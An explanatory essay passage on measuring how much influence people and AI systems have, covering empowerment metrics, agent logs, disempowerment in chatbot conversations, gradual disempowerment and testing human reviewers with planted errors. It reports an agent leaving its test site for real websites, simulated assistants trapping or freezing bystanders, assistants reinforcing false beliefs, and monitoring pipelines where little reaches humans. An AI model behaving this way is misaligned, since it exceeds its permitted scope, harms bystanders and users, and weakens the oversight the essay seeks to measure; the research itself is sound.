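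Joint empowerment can also be lower than the sum of individual empowerments. For example, if two people each have a switch that is normally off, and a lamp lights when either switch is on, each person can control the lamp alone and so has 1 bit of empowerment. Together they still have only 1 bit.

A joint score assumes that the members share a plan and carry it out accurately. *Learning to Choose* (2026) applies empowerment to a chain of AI agents in which each agent's output is the next one's input, and points out that misunderstandings and errors along the chain weaken the link between the original choice and the result. Human organisations have the same problem. If each agent passes on a yes-or-no instruction correctly 90% of the time, one agent transmits 0.531 bits, but a chain of five transmits only 0.079.

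Analysts who report "the human share" of influence should state how well they assume humans coordinate, and should make a comparable assumption about the AI systems. Treating all copies of an AI as one agent but each person as a separate agent would determine much of the result in advance.

### When both sides can gain

The rescaled Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index always sum to 1, so any increase in the AI systems' share lowers the humans' share. The other measures have no fixed total, but there is still a limit to how much influence people can have over a single outcome at once. If they act independently, the mutual information between each person's action and the outcome can't sum to more than the outcome's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no vote.

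Both sides can gain when there are more outcomes to control. If a new tool lets a person choose among 8 designs instead of 4, their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. Suppose the AI that built the tool also learns enough to go from 4 options to 64, or from 2 bits to 6. The human now has more options than before but a smaller share of the combined bits, 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI system that tries to increase human power may gain more power than the people it is helping. This could happen if it shares its research findings but only it can understand some of them. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem, as long as human power also rises.

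An AI gaining new options seems less of a problem when those options concern matters that people don't care about. It is more serious when the AI could use them to interfere with what people want to do. A person's score depends on how the analyst expects the AI to behave, so it can stay high while the AI is cooperative and fall sharply when the AI's behaviour changes. Analysts can get some warning of this from the AI's own score.

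### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also increase one person's influence by reducing someone else's. For example, an AI scheduler that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager leaves the manager's colleagues with fewer places to meet. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) finds that assistants designed for one user end up involving other people through shared use, connected resources, sensors and conversations on the user's behalf. Some of the people affected may never interact with the assistant.

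In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how often helping one person disempowers another. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching a goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its reward doesn't depend on how the bystander fares.

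To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with what it would be under an assistant that acts at random:

$$D = J(\text{random assistant}) - J(\text{trained assistant}).$$

Here J is the expected sum of the bystander's empowerment over the steps of an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. A positive D means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The paper uses mutual information at given action frequencies instead of the maximum that defines empowerment.

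The estimate at each step works as follows:

1. Make the bystander take one of its available actions, while the others act at random.
2. Let everyone act at random for two more steps, and record where the bystander ends up.
3. Repeat this many times for every action, and calculate how many bits the first action reveals about the final position.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

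| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered fewer bystanders once they could move any box, so more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Being able to move any box may have given them more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. The assistant's objective made a statistically significant difference only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant maximising empowerment has less reason to do this because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves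 at random.

In the layouts with the most disempowerment, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and waited inside it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

In the last case, the result depends heavily on the baseline. A random assistant might free the bystander by accident, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment. If the baseline were no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. The baseline may also help explain the 27% figure. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless.

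The paper's definition counts any loss, however small. If an assistant had no effect on the bystander, estimation errors could still produce an apparent loss in about half the layouts. Rates of 27% to 61% are therefore weak evidence that helping one person usually harms another. The 96% rate is much harder to attribute to chance, and the examples show that serious harm can happen.

The procedure can also miss harm, because the assistant acts at random while the procedure estimates the bystander's empowerment. The score therefore reflects where the assistant has left the boxes and whether it has frozen the bystander, but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that reliably undid everything the bystander did would disempower the bystander, but the estimate could miss this.

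The rates also depend heavily on the layouts. The generator put boxes next to the user and kept other boxes away from the bystander's initial path, so the user had more to gain and the bystander more to lose. In another experiment, where the agents had to collect a key before entering a goal, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts.

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerments. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user collected less.

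### Several agents seeking empowerment

In these experiments, the bystander did not adapt to the assistant. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that all respond to one another. Each agent tries to control its own future, and the others' actions add noise to the channel from its actions to its later state.

The formula for empowerment over one noisy quantity therefore gains a term Q, the power of this interference, which adds to the background noise N:

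$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N+Q}\right).$$

Suppose two agents act on the same quantity, each with signal power P = 10, and the noise power is N = 1. Each agent has 1.73 bits of influence if the other does nothing, but only 0.47 bits if the other is also sending signals. They have 2.20 bits if they are treated as a single agent that sends both signals, because neither signal then counts as noise.

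When there are several quantities, each agent must also decide how to divide its limited power among them. Shah and colleagues let the agents take turns choosing the best division, given the others' current choices, until none can gain by changing. The method approximates each agent's effects as proportional to its actions, which makes empowerment practical to compute for more than a hundred agents.

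They first applied it to two motorised pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic cord. Each agent tried to gain control over its own pendulum's angle. If one motor was much stronger, its agent usually swung its own pendulum upright and used the cord to hold the other back. If the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could reach the top, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When one agent tried to increase the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could get its pendulum upright even with a motor too weak to do so alone.

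They then simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which tends to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. When no agent sought empowerment, the flock came to move in a single direction and the average agent lost control over its own direction. When every agent sought empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

But this average measures only each agent's control over its own heading. A flock that moves together might push through an obstacle that would stop any one of its members, yet aligning would still lower the average. Likewise, B and C give up some freedom in how they vote when they form a bloc, even though as a group they gain influence over whether the motion passes.

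### Combining people's power into one score

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual powers I of the people h in a population with the formula

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The parameter ξ must be greater than 0 and sets how strongly the score favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the combined score is −log₂(1/32 + 1/2) = 0.91, although the total is still 6 bits. The person with less power contributes most of the sum inside the logarithm, so they largely determine the score.

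The axioms behind the formula resemble those for individual power, but two of them express views about fairness. Under the first, the score must rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Under the second, some losses to one person must be too large to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. Either one, combined with the remaining axioms, leads to this formula.

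Setting the parameter ξ to 1 gives limited protection to a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each, taking one person's bit lowers the score, however much power the other gains. With three people, raising the other two above 2 bits each more than offsets the loss. In general, the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people, so protecting everyone's last choice in a city of a million would require ξ to be about 20.

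For people with many options, a parameter of 1 allows more ordinary trade-offs. If someone with 100 options loses one, giving two more options to another person with 100, or five more to someone with 200, can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham mention these exchange rates in their 2025 version, which uses a parameter of 1.

The score also falls as the population grows. If n people all have I bits, the score is ξI − log₂ n. With ξ = 1, a population of eight billion people with 30 bits each has a score of about −2.9. Averaging over people instead of adding would remove this effect, but it would break another axiom, which requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged.

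The formula is unsuitable for scoring the AI side. One AI system with 20 bits scores 20, but 1,024 copies with 20 bits each score only 10 as a group, although together they can do at least as much as any one of them. The formula treats each copy as another individual who might lack power, which makes little sense when the goal is to measure what the AI systems can do together.

The aggregate score can also conflict with the human share of influence. When the two humans, B and C, vote separately and the exponent for individual power is 1, their aggregate score is −0.678. If B takes control of C's vote, the share of the rescaled Banzhaf index held by A, the AI, falls from 3/5 to 1/2, so the humans' share rises from 2/5 to 1/2. But the humans' aggregate score falls to −0.737, because C has lost all influence.

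Whether a measurement should include such a value judgement depends on its purpose. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula as an objective for AI systems, and an AI that has to choose whom to help needs a way to weigh people's interests. They call ξ a normative parameter. A plain sum would not be neutral either, since it counts a bit the same for someone with almost no choices as for someone with millions.

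But how much humans can influence an outcome is a separate question from how fairly they share that influence. A single score that mixes the two can fall either because people have lost control to AI or because power has moved from one person to another. It would be clearer to report separately what the group can do jointly and how power is distributed within it. Heitzig and Potham themselves mention the option of scoring groups by their collective capability to attain collective goals.

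### A comparison on which several measures agree

Some comparisons don't require choosing between the measures. Suppose every option of a weaker party has the same effect as some random mixture of a stronger party's options. If x is an option of the weaker party, z is an option of the stronger one and y is an outcome, this means that

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z \lambda(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid do(z)),$$

where λ(z | x) is the probability of z in the mixture that imitates x. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses essentially this condition to define having at least as much power. It also settles the order on several numerical measures:

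- **Empowerment.** The stronger party can imitate any coded message from the weaker one by drawing z at random from the right mixture. The outcome then depends on x only through z, so it can't carry more information about x than about z. The weaker party's empowerment is therefore no higher.
- **Largest shift in probability.** The probability of any event under x is a weighted average of its probabilities under the stronger party's options. It lies between the lowest and the highest of these, so the weaker party can't shift it further.
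- **Individual power under optimal pursuit.** For the same reason, the weaker party's best chance of attaining any goal is no higher. Individual power rises with each of these chances, so it is no higher either, provided that both parties have the same list of goals, exponent and delay.

A dominates B in this sense because A can match the effect of either of B's votes. If A votes yes two-thirds of the time, a motion has a 1/2 chance of passing, the same as when B votes yes. If A votes yes one-third of the time, the chance is 1/4, the same as when B votes no.

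A dominates even B and C acting together, because they can only set the probability between 0 and 1/2 while A flips a coin. If B and C instead form a bloc that flips a single coin, A has the same range. The two sides then tie on all three measures, which agrees with their equal shares under the voting power indices.

A group that can coordinate always dominates each of its members, because anything a member can do while the others carry on as usual is one of the random mixtures available to the group. The group's score on these three measures is therefore never lower than any member's score, although it can be lower than the sum of the members' scores.

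The measures can disagree about which party is ahead when neither dominates the other, which is common. Suppose a human committee can reliably choose either of two energy plans but cannot bring about two others. An AI system can aim for any of the four plans, but it succeeds only 70% of the time and otherwise produces one of the other three at random. Neither dominates, because the committee is more reliable but has fewer plans to choose from.

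| | Committee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.643 |
| Largest shift in probability | 1 | 0.6 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 1 | 1.485 |

The committee scores higher on two measures and the AI on the third. But the third result depends on how much the analyst values reliability. With an exponent of 2, the committee still has 1 bit of individual power, while the AI has only 0.971.

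## Estimating influence from data on AI systems and societies

The committee and the AI system were easy to compare because the example included their success rates. For real people and AI systems, an analyst has to estimate these rates from agents' logs, users' conversations or national statistics. These records show only what people and systems did, so they are better evidence of exercised influence than of potential influence.

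### Language model agents

A language model agent reads a description of its situation, chooses an action such as clicking a link, and then reads the result. If there were only a few possible situations, an analyst could count how often each action leads to each later one. Counting fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" look like different situations. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, describe a method called EELMA, first released in 2025, that avoids this problem:

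1. The analyst takes three things from a log: an observation, the action the agent took next, and another observation from a random number of steps later. Nearer steps are more likely.
2. A pretrained language model, adjusted by further training, turns each text into a list of numbers. Different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
3. Neural networks learn to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other logs. They do this both with and without the action as a clue.
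4. The analyst subtracts the networks' score without the action from their score with it, and averages the difference over the logs.

The difference approximates

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{later observation}\mid\text{current observation, action})}{P(\text{later observation}\mid\text{current observation})}.$$

For example, suppose an agent clicks "log in" and later reaches the settings page. If knowing about the click makes reaching that page four times as likely, this step contributes 2 bits. Song and colleagues call the average over all steps effective empowerment.

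They checked the method on text versions of two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and moving through a small grid with boxes, for which they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94. When a language model paraphrased the descriptions, estimates made by counting had typical errors of 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 bits for EELMA. These errors matter because agents in similar puzzles averaged only about 0.2 to 0.3 bits.

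Effective empowerment generally rose and fell with performance in the puzzles. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

The results were more mixed on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Song and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of site. On three, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. The correlation was only 0.39 when all the sites were pooled, so a score from one site is of little use for predicting performance on another.

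Some failures show what the method measures. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit but had a fairly high score, and in 40% of its logs it had left the test site for real websites. This makes the score a poor guide to success at the task, but the agent was controlling where it went, and someone monitoring it for safety would want to know that. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. The outcome partition was too fine in this test, since it treated different error messages as different results.

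### Why the estimate is of exercised influence

Empowerment uses the action frequencies that give the highest score, whereas EELMA uses the agent's actual frequencies. EELMA therefore doesn't count an agent's ability to delete a database if the agent never does so. For the puzzles, Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum score with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and found that agents achieved a smaller fraction of it as the puzzles became more complex.

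EELMA can also miss influence that an agent exercises. It does not count the effect of an action that the agent always takes in a given situation, just as the learned measure would give A about 0 bits for always voting yes. The actions in the logs vary partly because the researchers gave the agents varied goals, so the same agent could score lower at a company that used it for a single repetitive job.

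The opposite error is also possible because the method observes actions without intervening on them. An agent's goal can be a common cause of its current and later actions, like the adviser in the shareholder vote. Suppose an agent waits one second before tasks about prices and two seconds before tasks about reviews. The length of the wait helps predict which page the agent will reach, even though waiting doesn't affect where it goes. To remove this error, an analyst would have to replace some actions at random and see what changed.

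Despite these problems, the method may help spot moments when an agent gains access to something important. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and required agents to find them before doing any other task. One version of GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The true value can't be negative, so the approximation was off by at least 0.094 bits on average for the invalid entries. The difference is still large enough to be promising, but the test covered only one kind of event, which the researchers already knew to look for.

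### The satisfaction floor

A company usually has logs of its interactions with human users but can't ask them to repeat their tasks under every possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure for this case called the satisfaction floor. It is a lower bound on goal revelation, which is the information an interaction carries about the person's goal.

Suppose each user of an assistant has one of ten equally likely goals. The analyst needs two rates. The success rate p is the share of interactions that satisfy the user's own goal. The chance rate q is the share of all ten goals that the average interaction satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. The floor is

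$$d(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

| Success rate | Chance rate | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The floor falls by more than 60% when success falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The last row has the same success rate as the first, but more of the users' success is luck because the assistant now satisfies half of all the goals whatever the user asks for.

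As the fourth row shows, the floor would be above 0 even if the assistant reliably gave users something other than what they wanted, because the result would still carry information about their goals. An analyst should therefore always report whether success is above or below chance.

The calculation is easy and doesn't need much data. With 1,000 interactions, a success rate of 0.5 and a known chance rate of 0.1, the standard error of the floor is about 0.05 bits. Labelling the data is much harder. The analyst has to divide the logs into interactions, list the possible goals, and record which goals each interaction satisfied and which one the user was pursuing. Software can check whether some goals were met, such as saving a file in the right folder. But users often don't state their goals, and a labeller who infers them from how the conversation ended will tend to find that users got what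 they wanted.

A success rate can fail to reflect a loss of influence even if every request is labeled correctly. If users learn that an assistant never helps with certain requests, they may stop making them. The success rate would then stay high or even rise, even though users can achieve less than before. Measuring success on a fixed list of goals helps only if people still bring all of those goals to the assistant.

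Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor as a measurement and warn against using it as a training signal, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes that measure unreliable. An assistant trained to raise the floor could steer users towards easy goals, or learn what makes a labeller mark a goal as satisfied.

### Disempowerment in logged conversations

The satisfaction floor takes users' goals as given. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look at whether an assistant might distort what people believe, value or do. They count someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for three kinds of distortion:

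- **Reality distortion,** such as confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion,** such as deciding for a user whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion,** such as writing a user's breakup message word for word.

Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they did the study. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect users' privacy.

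Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe categories, occurring in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The share was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

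The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to the same conversation to say so.

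The model's ratings are another source of error. Over 95% of them were within one step of a human's rating, but one step separates moderate from severe. Wrongly rating even a small share of conversations as severe could greatly change a rate as low as 0.076%.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by rating over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Assistants or their users may have changed, or different people may have been leaving feedback. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

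Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The same was true when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but not when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Thumbs-up ratings would therefore be bad labels for the satisfaction floor. A user who asks for a finished love letter and gets one has achieved their goal, so the conversation would count as a success under the floor, while Sharma and colleagues might classify it as potential action distortion. I would worry more about a low floor for routine tasks, and more about a high distortion rate for personal ones.

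None of these percentages is a causal effect, because the study has no baseline. Someone who asks Claude to confirm a suspicion might otherwise have asked a friend who would have confirmed it too. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to run an experiment in which some users get an assistant that challenges such beliefs, then compare what those users believe and do with what the other users believe and do.

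### Gradual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the effects of individual conversations could spread to society as a whole. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they may compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are cheaper or more capable but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of what society produces could depart from what people want.

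*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing it. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, who then have money to spend as consumers.

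If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people are needed less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly points out that AI could remove a constraint on culture, which has historically had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive.

They also argue that one system can't be relied on to correct another. If automation left people without wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But this would weaken citizens' political position, because they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

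Some critics of the argument expect the same pressures to concentrate power in a few people's hands instead of taking it from humanity as a whole. This matters for measurement because the joint influence of all humans could stay high while most people lost nearly all of theirs. Other critics say the problem isn't new, since a majority of citizens already can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, and wealthy firms already get around laws. This is a fair objection to treating the present as a time of full human control, but it doesn't show that AI won't make the problem worse.

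A third objection is that sufficiently obedient AI would solve the problem, since it would extend its user's abilities like a prosthetic limb. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what it is told. The disagreement depends partly on whether people would keep the resources they need to use obedient AI. Someone who has lost their income may have an obedient assistant but be unable to pay for what they ask it to arrange.

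### Indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence with indicators for each system:

| System | Examples of proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's and AI's shares of GDP; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; amount AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | Share of popular content created mainly by AI; number and depth of relationships between people and AI |
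| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They also want early warnings of feedback between the systems, such as AI taking part in lobbying.

Most of these indicators measure how much people or AI systems take part, which is different from how much outcomes depend on them. Labour's share of US GDP has been about 60% for over a century. Suppose it fell to 30% because machines did more of the work, while people lived off dividends and still decided what to buy. Workers would lose bargaining power, but consumers might keep as much influence over what companies produced. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement as an open research question.

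The indicator closest to a measure of influence is how much democratic mechanisms affect outcomes. An analyst could estimate this by comparing places where a party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost, since very close results are almost random. If policies in the two groups became more alike over the years, votes might be losing their effect. But the parties might also have moved towards what most voters wanted, so the analyst would need to check whether policy still responded when voters changed their minds.

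### What an automation index measures

AI companies have begun to publish their own indicators. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic bases its R&D Automation Index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic rates this work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

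In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work at level AL4, where it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was at AL5.

The scale measures who carries out the steps, although "leads" is easy to read as a statement about influence. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that Claude "drives" the work. Suppose a researcher chooses one of two ideas to test, and Claude designs, runs and writes up the experiment exactly as the researcher would have done. Claude leads the task, but the researcher decided which idea the company tested. Now suppose a researcher directs every step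 but gets each direction by asking Claude what to do next. This task would score lower on the index, although Claude has more influence over it.

As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues, figures on AI use don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved.

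A percentage of work also gives no special weight to the decisions that matter most. An AI system could do 99% of the work on a new model without affecting what kind of model was built, if people made the few decisions that determined that. It could also have a large influence while doing only 1% of the work, if that work included choosing the research plan.

A causal measure would need an outcome, a baseline and an intervention. To measure Claude's effect on speed, Anthropic could assign similar projects at random to teams with and without Claude and compare how long the projects took. To measure its effect on direction, the company could sometimes replace Claude's recommended experiment with another reasonable one before showing it to staff. If the replacement changed which experiment staff ran in 70% of cases, the recommendation would have a large effect on the choice. The company could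 test a researcher's influence the same way, by changing the researcher's instruction and checking whether the result changes.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is cheaper but much less reliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review cites earlier METR research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also points out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, so the largest effects might come well before any work reaches AL5.

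### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Human supervision separates AL4 from AL5, so it matters whether the supervisors affect anything. A reviewer who approves 98% of an AI system's proposals might be checking carefully and finding few problems, or might be approving almost everything without reading it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers by sending them examples that they should flag.

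Planting errors in proposals is an intervention, so it measures a causal effect. Suppose reviewers reject 60 of 100 proposals with planted errors and 5 of 100 sound ones. An error then raises the chance of rejection by 55 percentage points. If they rejected 5 from each group, the effect would be zero, even though they would seem to have some control. If they caught none of the 100 errors, an analyst could be 95% confident that they catch no more than about 3% of errors like these.

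The pressure to approve without checking may grow as AI systems produce more work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has about 30,000 AI agents working at a time on its most-used internal platform. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that around 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human.

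With a system like this, the result of the test depends on where the tester plants the error. An error added to the 50 cases tests only the people who read them, while one added to an agent's transcript before any monitoring also tests the automated steps. If those steps passed on one planted error in ten and the human reviewers caught 60% of what they saw, the reviewers would catch only 6% of all the planted errors.

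Planted errors also have to resemble the problems that matter. One commenter on the post notes that such tests will focus on failures that are expected and easy to define. A reviewer might catch every broken line of code but approve a research plan that quietly changes the company's priorities. To test for this, the company could plant proposals that are technically sound but conflict with goals the reviewer has stated.

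The commenter adds that oversight can fail even when reviewers notice the problem, because an organisation may respond slowly or avoid acting for fear of liability. A fuller test would continue after the reviewer reported the problem, and record whether anyone stopped the work and how long it took.

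## Applying the measures to the long-run future

An analyst can plant errors in an AI system's proposals and find out within weeks whether its reviewers have any effect. But no experiment can measure their effect on the world in 2300, so a long-run score has to come from a model. The analyst makes the same five choices as in the shareholder vote, but each one can change the score enormously when the outcome is centuries away.

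### How influence fades

Suppose an act affects the distant future only through the state it leaves the world in next year. The distant future then can't contain more information about the act than next year's state does. For an act U, an earlier state X and a later state Y,

$$I(U;Y)\le I(U;X).$$

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, describe the data-processing inequality as a standard tool for proving impossibility results. The textbook *Quantum information theory* explains the inequality as meaning that lost information cannot be recovered.

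Suppose a country's founders choose between two constitutions, and each year there is a 1% chance that the country switches to the other one. The founders' average causal effect is multiplied by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 each year.

| Years after the choice | Average causal effect | Information about the choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.559 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

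After a century, the founders have kept 13% of their original influence by one measure and 1.3% by the other. The gap comes from the same squaring that made A's influence either 3 or 11 times B's, and it widens as the time horizon grows.

An analyst can put an upper limit on how much information survives without working out the whole history. For a two-valued state that starts out equally likely to be either value and flips with probability ε at each step, *Sum-of-Squares proofs of logarithmic Sobolev inequalities on finite Markov chains* (2021) gives (1 − 2ε)² as the largest fraction of the information that can survive a step. If ε is 0.01 per year, at most 96.04% survives each year, and at most 0.018 bits remain after a century. Polyanskiy and Wu show how to combine limits for single links into a limit for a network of causes, which is closer to how a decision affects a society.

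If the constitution can never change, the founders keep their 1 bit forever. In an intermediate case, the current constitution has a 1% chance each year, before any switch, of becoming permanent. The founders' average causal effect then levels off at 0.34, even after 10,000 years. Over long horizons, the chance that something becomes permanent can therefore matter far more than the size of an act's immediate effect.

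The inequality applies to the whole state of the world, but the information in one outcome can still grow. If a shareholder seals a will that passes her shares to one of two heirs in 50 years, the ownership of the shares contains no information about her choice until then, and 1 bit afterwards. The will carries the information in the meantime. Similarly, people who remember what the founders chose can undo every switch and keep the constitution in place. But the result then depends on those people too, because they could stop undoing the switches.

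### Recent control and early control

An agent may act for centuries without accumulating influence. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) calculates how much information a long series of control signals can carry about the final state. It finds that the total is bounded and that only recent control contributes effectively to the present state.

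This result requires a linear system, in which doubling a push doubles its effect, with bell-curve noise and a limit on the controller's total power. Tiomkin and colleagues demonstrated the limited window by simulating stable systems, which return to normal after a push, over periods of up to 10 seconds. Empowerment peaked sooner in systems that settled faster.

They also proved that the total is finite in unstable systems, where deviations grow, if the controller's power is limited and the final state is perfectly observable. But their formula for this case gives the most weight to early control, because its effects have the longest time to grow.

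Suppose someone pushes a system once, and a random shock of the same typical size as the push hits it every year. If 90% of any deviation survives each year, the state after a century contains about 10⁻¹⁰ bits of information about the push. If deviations instead grow by 10% a year, the effect of the push becomes almost 14,000 times larger over the century. The effects of the shocks grow too, so the information about the push falls at first, then levels off at 0.14 bits.

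Tiomkin and colleagues suggest approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one over a small range. This may work for a pendulum near its balance point, but a society can change too much in a century for the approximation to be reliable. Their result shows what follows if history behaves like a stable linear system, but it is not evidence that history does.

### Affecting the future without steering it

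In systems that are very sensitive to small causes, almost any act can change the distant future. A short conversation might delay a couple's journey home and change which child they conceive. That child will affect other people's lives, including when those people have children. Over several centuries, one delay could change the identities of much of the population.

The person who started the conversation still has no way to steer the result. To see why, extend the two-switch lamp to eight billion switches, one for each person, so that it lights when an odd number of them are on. If everyone sets their switch by a fair coin flip, the measures give each person these scores:

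| Measure | Each person's score |
|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 |
| Arrow strength | 1 bit |
| Average causal effect | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 0 bits |

Anyone could have changed the result by flipping their switch, so everyone counts as fully responsible. The arrow strengths add up to eight billion bits, although the lamp has only two possible states. But nobody who is uncertain about even one other switch can make the lamp more likely to be on, so the measures that assign each person zero influence are better for questions about who steers the long-run future.

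As with two switches, someone who could see all the other switches before choosing would have 1 bit of empowerment. An AI system that became much better at predicting the effects of its actions could therefore gain influence without gaining any new actions. This would be hard to notice by monitoring only its permissions and resources.

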